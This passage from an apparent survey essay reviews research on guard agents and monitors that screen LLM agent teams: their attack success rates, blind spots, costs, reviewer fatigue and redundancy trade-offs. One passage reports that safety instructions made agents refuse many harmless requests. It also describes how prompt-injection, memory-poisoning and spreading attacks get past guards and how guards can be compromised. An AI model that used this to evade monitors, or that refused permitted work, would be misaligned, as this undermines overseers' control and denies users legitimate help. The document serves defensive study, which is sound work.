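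Luo, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Guided and Domain Applicable Safeguards for Enhanced Security*, built G4D, a system of three agents that process a question before the chatbot answers it. One agent infers the user's intention and looks up the subject on Wikipedia, another rephrases the question, and a third writes advice for the chatbot on how to respond. On dangerous chemistry and biology questions, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 45.3% of the time with no defence, 16.7% with one agent, 6.7% with two and 0% with three.

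The steady improvement came with new tasks as well as more agents. The one-agent version only inferred intentions, and the two-agent version had no agent to write the advice. In a separate test on a weaker model, leaving out the advice raised the attack success rate from 1.3% to 36.0%, whereas leaving out the inferred intention raised it to 8.7%. The third agent's task probably mattered more than the increase in the number of agents.

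Luo and colleagues also combined G4D with AutoDefense, so that G4D handled the question and AutoDefense checked the answer. On five of six sets of attacks, the pair did at least as well as either system alone. On the sixth, 22.6% of attacks succeeded against the pair, compared with 5.7% against AutoDefense alone. G4D rewrites the question and so changes the answers that AutoDefense has to judge, which may explain the result. The argument for adding guards assumes that a new guard does not affect the existing guards' verdicts.

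### A hospital team of reviewers

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, came closer to separating the number of agents from their roles. They organised agents in three tiers, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Each tier reviewed a case and could escalate it to the next, and a final agent read all the opinions and decided. The agents answered questions from medical safety benchmarks and reviewed one another, so they were not guarding a separate team of working agents.

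When the researchers removed one tier at a time, the safety score fell most without the first tier and least without the third. They concluded that the first tier is critical. That may be true, but the first tier had three agents and the third had one, and far fewer cases reached the third. The test doesn't separate the importance of a tier's role from the effects of how many agents it had and how many cases reached it.

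In a more informative test, Kim and colleagues kept the agents but gave all of them the same tier's role. The tiered system outscored each of the three versions by more than 3.2%. Of the tests in these studies, this comes closest to comparing equal numbers of agents, and it favours dividing the work. However, a single agent that played all the roles in turn scored only slightly lower than the full team. On that benchmark, much of the benefit seems to have come from considering a case from several points of view, which doesn't necessarily require several agents.

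The gap was wider on the four benchmarks scored in percentages. With Gemini 2.5 Pro used throughout, the tiered team beat the single role-playing agent by 1.1 to 6.9 points and a majority vote by 6.8 to 11.7 points. On two of the four, the vote did worse than one agent with no special instructions. The tiered team's final agent also had worked examples to consult, which may account for some of the team's lead.

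Putting the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above scored almost as well as using the strongest model everywhere, while the reverse order was less safe. This makes sense because a specialist in a higher tier can't correct a case that the first-tier nurse never escalates.

### A guard on each agent, and guards over the system

Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, provide the best evidence so far that guards with different views add something to one another. Their system has three layers:

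- A *local guard* reads what goes into and out of a single agent, including its tool calls and their results.
- *Structural checks*, which are fixed rules, test whether a message follows a permitted route between agents, has a permitted format and uses only permitted capabilities.
- *Semantic checks* use a language model to compare a message with a written charter that sets out what each agent's job covers.

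Any layer can let an event pass, return it to the agent with feedback, ask the user to confirm it, or block it. The system applies the strictest verdict.

Kachuee and colleagues tested the system with three agent models on six benchmarks, four with teams of agents and two with single agents. Without guards, between 27.1% and 30.9% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With all three layers, between 4.2% and 8.8% succeeded, a reduction of 71.5% to 86.3%. The agents' success on harmless tasks fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

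The researchers then switched layers on and off for agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra. The table combines their six benchmarks into two groups, weighting each benchmark by its number of attacks.

| Layers in use | Attack success, single agents | Attack success, teams | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 14.0% | 27.1% |
| Structural checks | 37.4% | 13.3% | 26.4% |
| Semantic checks | 35.3% | 5.5% | 21.7% |
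| Local guard | 5.3% | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| Local guard and semantic checks | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| All three | 4.7% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

Used alone, the local guard performed better overall than the semantic checks, but more than half of the 6,615 attacks were on single agents, where it works best. On teams, the semantic checks did about twice as well as the local guard. The difference was largest on a benchmark of attacks that spread from one agent to another, where the local guard lowered the success rate from 24.0% to 23.8% and the semantic checks lowered it to 12.0%.

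The two layers also worked better together than independent guards would have. Attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time without either layer, 7.8% with only the local guard, and 21.7% with only the semantic checks. If the layers were independent, combining them would have given a success rate of 6.2%. The actual rate was 5.1%, because each layer was strong where the other was weak. The language-model checks all ran on the same model, Google's Gemma-4-26B, but their different views of the system were enough to make them complementary, much as separate records were enough for Zanolini's guards.

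In one case, an agent that was supposed to prepare a quiz for one student received a request for every student's individual records. The local guard let it through. The structural checks also passed it because its route and format were permitted. The semantic checks blocked it because it went beyond the agent's charter.

A company might not do as well as the benchmarks suggest. An OpenAI model wrote the charters after reading each benchmark's documentation and a set of sample cases, which were separate from the test cases but came from the same source. A company has to write its own charters, usually without examples of the attacks it will face. A guard also may not be the best way to close every gap. Another method, which keeps untrusted information away from the part of the agent that makes plans, cut attackers' success rate to 1.2% on the benchmark of spreading attacks, but it reduced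 useful work too much across all six benchmarks.

The experiment did not include a second copy of the local guard, so adding a layer changed both the number of guards and what they covered. This hardly matters for attacks that spread between agents, because the local guard let through 23.8 of every 24 attacks that succeeded without it, and a second copy would add almost nothing.

### Watching the pattern of communication

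A guard can also look at the whole network of agents and channels, and at how one agent's messages affect the others. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that does this after every round of conversation. It turns each agent's messages into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. A *graph neural network*, a model that works on networks of connected points, then adjusts each agent's numbers using those of the agents that sent it messages, and estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. The guard cuts the outgoing channels of suspicious agents, so they can still receive messages but can't send any.

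A single guard, trained on teams of 8 agents, was used without retraining on teams of 20 to 80. In the team of 80, the share of agents that behaved wrongly grew from 0.31% to 22.81% over three rounds without the guard, and to 2.19% with it. In a team of 65, where the attack spread further, the guard reduced the final share from 50.77% to 11.54%.

The guard didn't always help. When the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the attack came through their tools, more agents misbehaved with the guard than without it in all four network layouts tested. In a chain of agents, for example, the share that misbehaved rose from 20.83% without the guard to 29.16% with it. The guard also can't act until an agent has said something suspicious, and by then a payment may have gone out.

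Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, moved the check to before delivery. Their guard adds each incoming message to a simulated copy of the team and uses a graph neural network to estimate how its influence would spread. Each layer of the network stands for roughly one round of conversation. A second network, trained only on normal conversations, then tries to reconstruct the simulated state of each agent and of the whole team. It does this badly when a state is unlike anything in its training, so a large error is a warning. The guard flags a message if the error for any agent, or for the team, exceeds:

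median normal error + 3 × 1.4826 × (median distance of the normal errors from their median)

If the normal errors follow a bell curve, this threshold is about three standard deviations above the mean. The guard blocks flagged messages from outside. If someone has tampered with a message between two agents, the guard asks the sender to rewrite it so both agents can keep working.

Across four kinds of attack on teams of eight agents, the average attack success rate was 34.62% with no defence, 17.36% with G-Safeguard and 5.37% with SAIGuard. Teams also got 89.83% of their tasks right with SAIGuard, compared with 79.52% with G-Safeguard. Shi and colleagues also tested SAIGuard on teams of up to 80 agents, where it again had the lowest attack success rate.

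Most of the guard's advantage over G-Safeguard probably comes from checking messages before delivery, rather than from viewing the whole team. Without the simulation, the guard caught 96.7% of the risky messages, compared with 99.0% for the full version. The simulation still helped, cutting misses by about two-thirds.

Shi and colleagues motivate the design with a small trial in which an attack on a team of six changed each agent's state by at most 3.00% but the whole team's state by 51.78%. If the team's state is a sum or average of the agents' states, its percentage change can be that much larger only when the agents' normal states nearly cancel out, so that the change is divided by a very small number. The growth from 0.31% to 22.81% in G-Safeguard's team of 80 is better evidence that harm can start small and spread.

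### One guard in place of many

Eighty agents that can all send messages to one another have 80 × 79, or 6,320, directed channels. Putting a separate LLM judge on each channel would be impractical, and no judge would see a harm that builds up over three channels. A guard that reads the whole network can cover all 6,320 and might detect such a harm. For harms of this kind, one such guard may be more useful than any number of local ones.

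But the company then depends on that one guard. Suppose each guard is offline 1% of the time. With a separate guard on each of 80 agents, 0.8 agents are unguarded on average, and many are very unlikely to be unguarded at once. With one guard over the whole system, the average is the same, but all 80 agents are unguarded together for about seven hours a month. In G-Safeguard's tests, an attack reached more than a fifth of the team within three rounds of conversation.

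Guards also need a trustworthy view of the system. Kachuee and colleagues assume that the software carrying the agents' messages is secure and lets the guards see and stop everything that passes through it. If an outside supplier runs one of the agents, the guards see only what that agent sends and receives. The system-wide guard would miss a harmful tool call made inside that agent, and no local guard could be there to catch it.

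Keeping some local guards limits the damage if the semantic checks are lost, but the two kinds of guard are poor substitutes for each other. In the *MAS-Guard* results, removing the semantic checks from a system with both would raise the success rate of attacks on teams from 5.2% to 10.8%, which is still below the 14.0% with no guards. Removing the local guard instead would raise the success rate of attacks on single agents from 5.0% to 35.3%.

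### Roles, numbers or computation

In most of these studies, a team with specialised roles did better on particular benchmarks than a smaller team or a single agent. This doesn't show that specialisation was the reason, because a specialised team usually also has more agents, writes more text and uses more computation, and any of these could help on its own.

In AutoDefense, Zeng and colleagues observed that a single agent tends to skip some of the reasoning steps in its instructions, whereas separate agents each have to write theirs out. Where three agents did better, the cause could have been the division of labour or just the extra reasoning. Making the single agent write as much as the three together would have helped to separate these two explanations. *QuadSentinel* (2025), which describes a team of guards with divided roles, leaves a similar question open. Replacing its two levels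 of referee with one made the system block too much, but the change removed both a role and a round of review, so the loss of either could have been the cause.

A fair test would compare the specialised guards with an equal number of identical ones, give both groups the same amount of computation, and hold the false-alarm rate fixed. Kim and colleagues met the first condition with their single-tier teams on one medical benchmark.

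How much this gap in the evidence matters depends on what the existing guards can see. If every guard at the invoice company reads only one bill at a time, the company doesn't need a controlled experiment to know that another guard of the same kind won't find duplicates. The studies are much less help if the company already has a guard that reads the ledger but misses a tenth of the duplicates. The best option could then be a second ledger guard, a specialist in duplicates, or more computation for the existing guard.

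## What extra guards cost

A second ledger guard, a specialist in duplicates and more computation for the existing guard all have drawbacks. Each payment has to wait while the guards check it. The guards use computation and exchange messages with the agents and perhaps with one another. They stop some genuine payments, and someone has to spend time reviewing the payments they escalate. They can also make the working agents rely less on each other's messages, so the team cooperates less.

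### How the costs grow

*Coordination overhead* is the time, computation, messages and lost work that result from adding agents to a system. How fast it grows depends on whether the guards work in parallel, in sequence or through discussion.

*StepGuard* (2026) reports the time and tokens used by a single guard model that checks an agent's tool calls. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, each check took 0.6 seconds and produced about 195 tokens (words or parts of words). A task needed 4.22 checks on average, so the guard added 2.5 seconds to a total of about 35 seconds.

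Suppose a company installs ten guards. If they check each action in parallel, the action waits for the slowest guard. If they check it in sequence, each guard starts after the previous one approves, so the delays add up. Nearly all actions are harmless, so nearly all go through all ten guards. If the guards discuss an action, each one reads everything said so far before replying. With *n* guards and *r* rounds, there are *nr* replies, and the guards together read *nr*(*nr* − 1)/2 earlier messages, so the amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of guards.

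| Arrangement | Delay per task | Tokens written per task | Earlier messages read per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 2.5 s | 825 | 0 |
| Ten in parallel | 2.5 s | 8,250 | 0 |
| Ten in sequence | 25 s | 8,250 | 0 |
| Ten in a three-round discussion | 76 s | 24,750 | 435 |

These figures assume that all the guards are equally fast and that a reply in a discussion takes no longer than a separate verdict. The second assumption understates how long discussion takes. Parallel checking is the obvious choice when delay matters most, but the company pays for all ten checks even when the first guard alone would have stopped the action.

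How much harmless work the guards stop depends mainly on the combination rule. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions a day, going from one guard to five, any of which could block an action, raised false alarms from about 1,000 a day to 4,900. If a person needs two minutes to clear each one, the company needs about twenty full-time reviewers instead of four.

Blocked actions also create more messages and checks. In *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), guards tell the agent what was wrong with a call, and the agent revises it and tries again. If the call keeps failing, the guard blocks it permanently and alerts a person. With ten guards, every retry could mean ten more checks.

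### Measured delays and blocked work

A guard that adds little delay can still use a lot of computation. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. Depending on the group, harmless tasks took an average of 6 to 12 seconds with Progent, 15 to 40 seconds with the paper's own defence, Tool-Guard, and 34 to 82 seconds with Drift. Progent was faster than Tool-Guard but used more than twice as many tokens.

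*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guards on simulated household robots. Guards that used only fixed rules added almost no delay, small trained classifiers added a little, and guards that called a language model added the most. Some of the slow guards were called rule-based but used a language model to check the rules. No guard was best at all three of preventing harm, running quickly and letting safe tasks finish.

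Blocking harmless work can do much more damage than delaying it. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites an AgentDojo result in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. A company would probably not accept a drop that large even from a single guard.

A guard can also reduce task completion in just one part of a business. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a rule-based guard that blocked 104 tool calls in 65 of 400 test conversations. The drop in completed tasks came from the retail cases, so an average over all cases would have understated the problem there.

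Guards can also help agents complete more tasks. Naik and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells an agent platform, tested three guards that check for ordinary mistakes such as a missing parameter or a skipped step. The guards rescued 19.9% of the runs that would have failed and had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. These mistakes are easier to correct than fraud, but the result shows that an agent can still finish a task after a guard blocks one of its calls.

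### What extra agents cost a working team

Guards that discuss their verdicts start to resemble a team of working agents, and researchers have studied the costs of such teams in more detail. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- *Independent* agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
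- In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- *Decentralised* agents debate with one another.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and also lets agents exchange some messages directly.

The researchers ran 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks included financial analysis, web research and software repair. They kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same, so a team had to share the amount of computing that a single agent could use alone. All the agents were workers, not guards.

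| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead | Tasks solved | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Overhead here means the extra turns of reasoning a team takes compared with a single agent. Kim and colleagues estimated that doubling a team's size roughly triples its turns, and that ten agents would need about 157 turns. The 157-turn figure is extrapolated from averages for much smaller teams.

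The benefit depended on the task. Centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. Across all the benchmarks, teams scored 0.3% lower on average. The most reliable finding was that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

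The study uses "error amplification" for two different quantities. The *trace-level* measure in the table uses records of the runs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The *task-level* measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give slightly lower values, 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centralised ones. Independent agents therefore failed about a fifth more tasks than a single agent, not 17 times as many.

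On both measures, teams with a checking step contained errors better than independent agents did. In a separate count of factual errors, teams whose agents checked one another made 22.7% fewer than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. But the centralised teams needed almost four times as many turns as a single agent and solved no more tasks.

These results support having a check, but they don't measure the overhead of a guard. An orchestrator also plans and assigns the work, so a guard should add much less than 285%. Separate guards also differ from the independent agents, whose answers were never compared, because any guard with a veto can stop an error. The rapid growth in turns is more likely to apply to guards, provided they discuss their verdicts.

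*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent, all using GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Each system answered 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks three times. The single agent got 76.65% right. One multi-agent system, EvoAgent, got 79.70% right but used 1.27 times as many tokens as the single agent. The other five scored 1.71 to 8.76 percentage points lower than the single agent, and one of them, ChatEval, used 4.34 times as many tokens.

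While discussing 371 mathematics problems, ChatEval's agents changed 36 correct first answers to wrong ones and corrected only 6 wrong ones. If guards talked each other out of correct warnings in the same way, a company would be paying for discussion that caused more misses.

Adding agents didn't always increase token use, though. On a benchmark of research tasks, a system called Jarvis solved 46.7% of the tasks, while the single agent solved 37.6%, and Jarvis used 28% fewer tokens. Fu and colleagues ran that test only once.

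Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, varied only the number of agents, from one to eight copies of the same model that responded in turn. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents, as the formula for discussions predicts. Accuracy often rose and then fell as agents were added. In one test on abstract algebra, it was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers had padded the conversations to the same length, so longer text alone couldn't explain the fall. But each percentage is based on 51 answers, so the drop from four agents to eight is only four answers.

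Larger teams can get more done in total while wasting more effort. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks when the group doubled from 10 agents to 20, but nearly all became less efficient. Gemini-2.5-Pro's efficiency score fell from 99.8% to 73.2% because agents struggled to keep up with requests from so many others.

### Whether the costs of stacked defences add up

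Bhowmik tested four defences that protect an agent's memory from planted information, first separately and then together. One used fixed patterns to find suspicious phrases, and another checked where each message came from. The third used a language model to check whether each incoming message looked suspicious, and the fourth used it to check whether each memory the agent retrieved should be trusted. All the conversations were harmless, so the test measured only the defences' downsides.

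The first two defences made no model calls and added no tokens, while the third increased token use by 1.5% and the fourth by 3.0%. All four together increased it by 4.5%, the sum of their separate increases. The defences didn't exchange messages, so token use didn't show the faster growth seen in discussions.

The evidence is less clear on whether the losses in useful work add up. Bhowmik found no measurable loss of accuracy from any single defence or from all of them together, but the test could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. The first two defences never blocked anything, and the third blocked the same three messages out of 750 in every run, so the defences had little opportunity to compound one another's false alarms.

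The accuracy figures also missed some of the interference. The fourth defence, used alone, withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, only 2 contained anything that justified withholding them. Withholding most of the others made no difference to the answer, but a payment agent could make a mistake if it lost a supplier's correct bank details.

An earlier version of the study reported that this defence reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from a change of model between the two conditions. A company that installs a guard and updates its agents in the same week could easily misattribute the update's effect to the guard in the same way.

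### Agents that trust each other less

A team can also become less useful when its agents grow suspicious. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent malicious instructions to one agent, which could pass them on to the rest. The researchers tested two kinds of defence, a safety instruction and a planted memory of having safely handled a malicious request, on five OpenAI models that are now old. Each defence had a passive version, which taught agents to refuse malicious requests, and an active version, which also taught them to resist the spread of those requests.

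In a separate test, the researchers gave agents strange but harmless requests and counted how many they accepted.

| Defence | Runs without the harmful outcome | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions made the team safer but much less cooperative. One version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of the harmless requests without a defence but only 16.7% with the active instruction. The planted memories barely reduced cooperation, and the active memory gave the best protection, so the "tax" in the title isn't inevitable. However, accepting odd but harmless requests is only a rough measure of how well a team works together.

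Peigné and colleagues changed the agents and used no outside guards. A guard that silently blocks a payment needn't make the agents more suspicious, but some guards write to the agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a scanner that adds a warning to the text the agent reads when a web page or file appears to contain planted instructions. Frequent warnings from ten guards might make agents refuse each other's legitimate requests, but none of these studies tested this.

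### When the costs make a system less safe

The burden of extra guards can also undo the protection they were supposed to provide. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that escalates more actions can be less safe than one that escalates fewer. A reviewer can read five requests carefully, but by the three-hundredth may approve a malicious action out of habit.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated guard stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline.

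Anthropic sells that guard, and the testers weren't protecting their own files. Testers who hurried may also have been more likely to get past 50 requests. Even the fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can explain only part of the problem.

If those rates held for the invoice company, extra guards could easily make it less safe. Suppose its guards only escalate suspicious payments, and a person makes the final decision. One guard escalates 90% of the bad payments, and a fresh reviewer stops 17% of those, or 15.3% of all bad payments. Three guards escalate 99.9%, but they produce so many false alarms that the reviewer tires and stops only 5% of those. Adding two guards therefore cuts the share of bad payments stopped by about two-thirds, even though each guard works well.

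However, people don't necessarily read requests more closely when they receive fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a system in which users wrote their own rules about when an agent had to ask. These users saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond the agent's task than users of the other systems, but approved more of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, users had approved 133. A company that halves its alarms therefore still needs to check whether its reviewers read the remaining ones.

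High approval rates outside experiments are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests, but most are probably harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver and shouldn't count as evidence of trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a more encouraging result, that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Some of them may have shifted their attention to where it is more useful.

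People also remove guards that get in their way. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had approved everything automatically because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. The paper also found that requests often showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user couldn't always judge it. The reports can't show how often switching off the checks leads to harm, because they leave out sessions in which nobody reported a problem.

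All this evidence is about people, mostly programmers, who approve an agent's actions one at a time. None of these studies followed a company as it added guard agents, so the claim that too many guards lead companies to remove them is still conjecture. A finance department could plausibly loosen its guards if they kept delaying suppliers' payments.

### Putting cheap filters first

Most actions arguably don't need every guard. If a fast filter takes time *c*₁ per action and passes a share *q* of actions to guards that together take *c*₂, the average time per action is *c*₁ + *qc*₂. The saving can be large because fixed rules run quickly. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) measured rule-based checks at about a quarter of a millisecond or less, compared with 600 milliseconds for the guard in *StepGuard*. If rules settled 74.2% of actions, as in *StepShield*, ten 600-millisecond guards in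 sequence would add an average of 1.5 seconds per action instead of 6.

In Anthropic's guard for Claude Code, fixed rules first let through actions such as reading a file. A language model then gives a quick yes-or-no verdict on the rest, with instructions to block when in doubt. The model reasons at length only about the actions it flags. On 10,000 real tool calls, the quick check flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, so the slower check rarely had to run. The slower check cut this false-alarm rate to 0.4%.

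This design also saves people's time. When the guard blocks an action, it tells the agent why and lets it look for a safer way. The system alerts a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Most false alarms therefore require one retry and never reach a reviewer.

But like any confirmation step, the slower check also clears some harmful actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic calls the guard a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action.

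A company that copies this design also has to choose carefully what the fixed rules let through. If the invoice company releases every bill under €100 from a known supplier without further checks, it saves a lot of computation, but no guard will review a duplicate bill for €90.

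## Failures that extra guards bring with them

A guard can cause harm that wouldn't have happened without it, so adding one can make a system less safe even if every guard has a veto. This is a different problem from slowness or false alarms, which don't stop a guard from doing its intended job.

The best-known version of this worry comes from nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: an added component can cause a fault that disables all the others, people relax when they know others are also checking, and people take more risks when they feel safe.

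Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy, as Sagan discussed it, has little relevance to guarding nuclear sites. Engineers call a part *redundant* if another part can do its job when it fails. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary of the objection in *How a System Backfires*, one guard can't necessarily do the whole job, so extra guards aren't really spares. The objection is weaker for AI guards. A guard with a veto can stop a payment alone, so a second one that can detect the same harm is a spare.

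### A guard as one more thing that can fail

Sagan explained the first premise with jet engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying after the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them.

Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of redundancy in aviation, gives an example with simple numbers. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can fly on a single engine. With *n* engines:

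chance of losing the aircraft = 1 − 0.99*ⁿ* + 0.09*ⁿ*

Here 1 − 0.99*ⁿ* is the chance that at least one engine explodes, and 0.09*ⁿ* is the chance that they all fail without exploding. Sagan assumed that 40% of failures were catastrophic, which changes the formula to 1 − 0.96*ⁿ* + 0.06*ⁿ* if engines still fail one time in ten.

| Engines | Chance of loss, 10% of failures catastrophic | Chance of loss, 40% catastrophic |
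|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 15.1% |

Two engines are the safest choice in both columns, and with Sagan's 40%, three are more dangerous than one. Each new engine prevents fewer total failures than the one before, while the risk of an explosion keeps growing. Real engines are far more reliable than this, but Boeing reached the same conclusion from its own figures when it gave the 777 two engines.

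AI guards can have the same problem. A guard needs access to the company's records to judge a payment, and some guards can also freeze an agent or change its permissions. Suppose that each month an intruder has a 1% chance of taking over any given guard and using its access to make 50 bad payments. Each guard then adds half a bad payment a month on average. If the guards' misses are independent and each guard misses 10%, the invoice team's 100 attempted bad payments lead to these totals:

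| Guards | Bad payments that all guards miss | Bad payments through a compromised guard | Total a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The third guard helps a little, but the fourth does harm. If all the guards have trouble with the same bills, as in the earlier example where two guards missed the same 5%, the best number of guards rises to five or six, because each new guard still catches some hard cases. But the total never falls below about 4.2.

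A company can greatly reduce this risk by limiting what its guards can do. If a guard can only read records and object to payments, an intruder who controls it can read those records but can't send money. The intruder can also suppress the guard's objections, which leaves the company with only its other guards for protection. Or the intruder can object to everything, which stops all payments.

Payments can also stop by accident if the system treats a missing verdict as an objection. If ten guards are each independently offline 1% of the time, at least one is offline 9.6% of the time, and the company could not pay anyone for about 70 hours a month.

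### Traitors among the guards

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan that a larger force can also cope better with a traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard is on the attackers' side, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among twenty guards should make little difference. A larger force also has enough people for a *two-person rule*, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version.

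Bunn's first point applies to AI guards that vote, since one compromised guard has less influence among twenty than among five. It doesn't apply to guards that each have a veto, because any one of the twenty can still stop all the work.

The two-person rule is useful for the most drastic powers, such as freezing the whole team of agents. Suppose each of ten guards has a 1% chance a month of wrongly demanding a freeze. The monthly chance of a mistaken freeze is 9.6% if any one guard can impose it, but 0.4% if two must agree. With only two guards, the rule would be risky, because a real emergency would go unanswered if either missed it. With ten guards that each recognise 90% of emergencies, at least two are almost certain to respond. These figures assume independent errors, so ten copies of one model would do worse.

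A guard might also be the problem. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Bunn and Sagan later wrote together, warns that organisations proud of their staff's loyalty may assume that only other organisations have traitors. Its example is Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister whose own bodyguards killed her in 1984. In a panel discussion published by CISAC (2017), Stanford's centre for international security, Sagan recalled that the exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work on insider threats existed.

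### Checking less because others are checking

Sagan's second premise, *social shirking*, is that people who know someone else is checking may leave the work to them, so it doesn't apply to engines. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that social shirking helps explain the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were apparently upside down even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. That is a guess about one accident, and the reviewers could have missed the fault for other reasons.

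How much shirking matters depends on how quickly it grows. In Sagan's model, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn pointed out that no public data supported this choice and tried multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. If each of *n* guards has effectiveness *e*, the force as a whole has effectiveness 1 − (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*, which gives:

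| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

Six guards presumably protect a site better than none. Bunn considered the multiplying models more plausible, because site operators keep hiring large guard forces. He also suggested that extra guards could make each one more effective, since guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. But he noted that a site that hires in a hurry may cut training and background checks. Bunn proposed measuring these effects in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, although guards who know that a test is under way are unlikely to shirk.

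Shirking can cancel the benefit of adding a second AI guard with a veto. If each guard misses 10% when it works alone and their misses are independent, two guards do worse than one only if each begins to miss more than √0.1, or about 32%. With the correlation of 0.43 that Yang measured for two LLM judges, the threshold falls to about 19%, so it takes much less shirking to cancel the benefit.

### Whether AI guards shirk

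AI guards have one advantage over people here: a company can avoid telling them about one another. But some designs do tell them, or show one guard another's verdict. There is little direct evidence on whether a guard then checks less carefully, but several experiments on related situations give some idea.

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) asked three models to find an identifier by linking facts in system logs. The prompt also suggested a wrong identifier. They then told the models that named auditors would evaluate their answers. The auditors didn't exist, and the models acted as workers, not guards.

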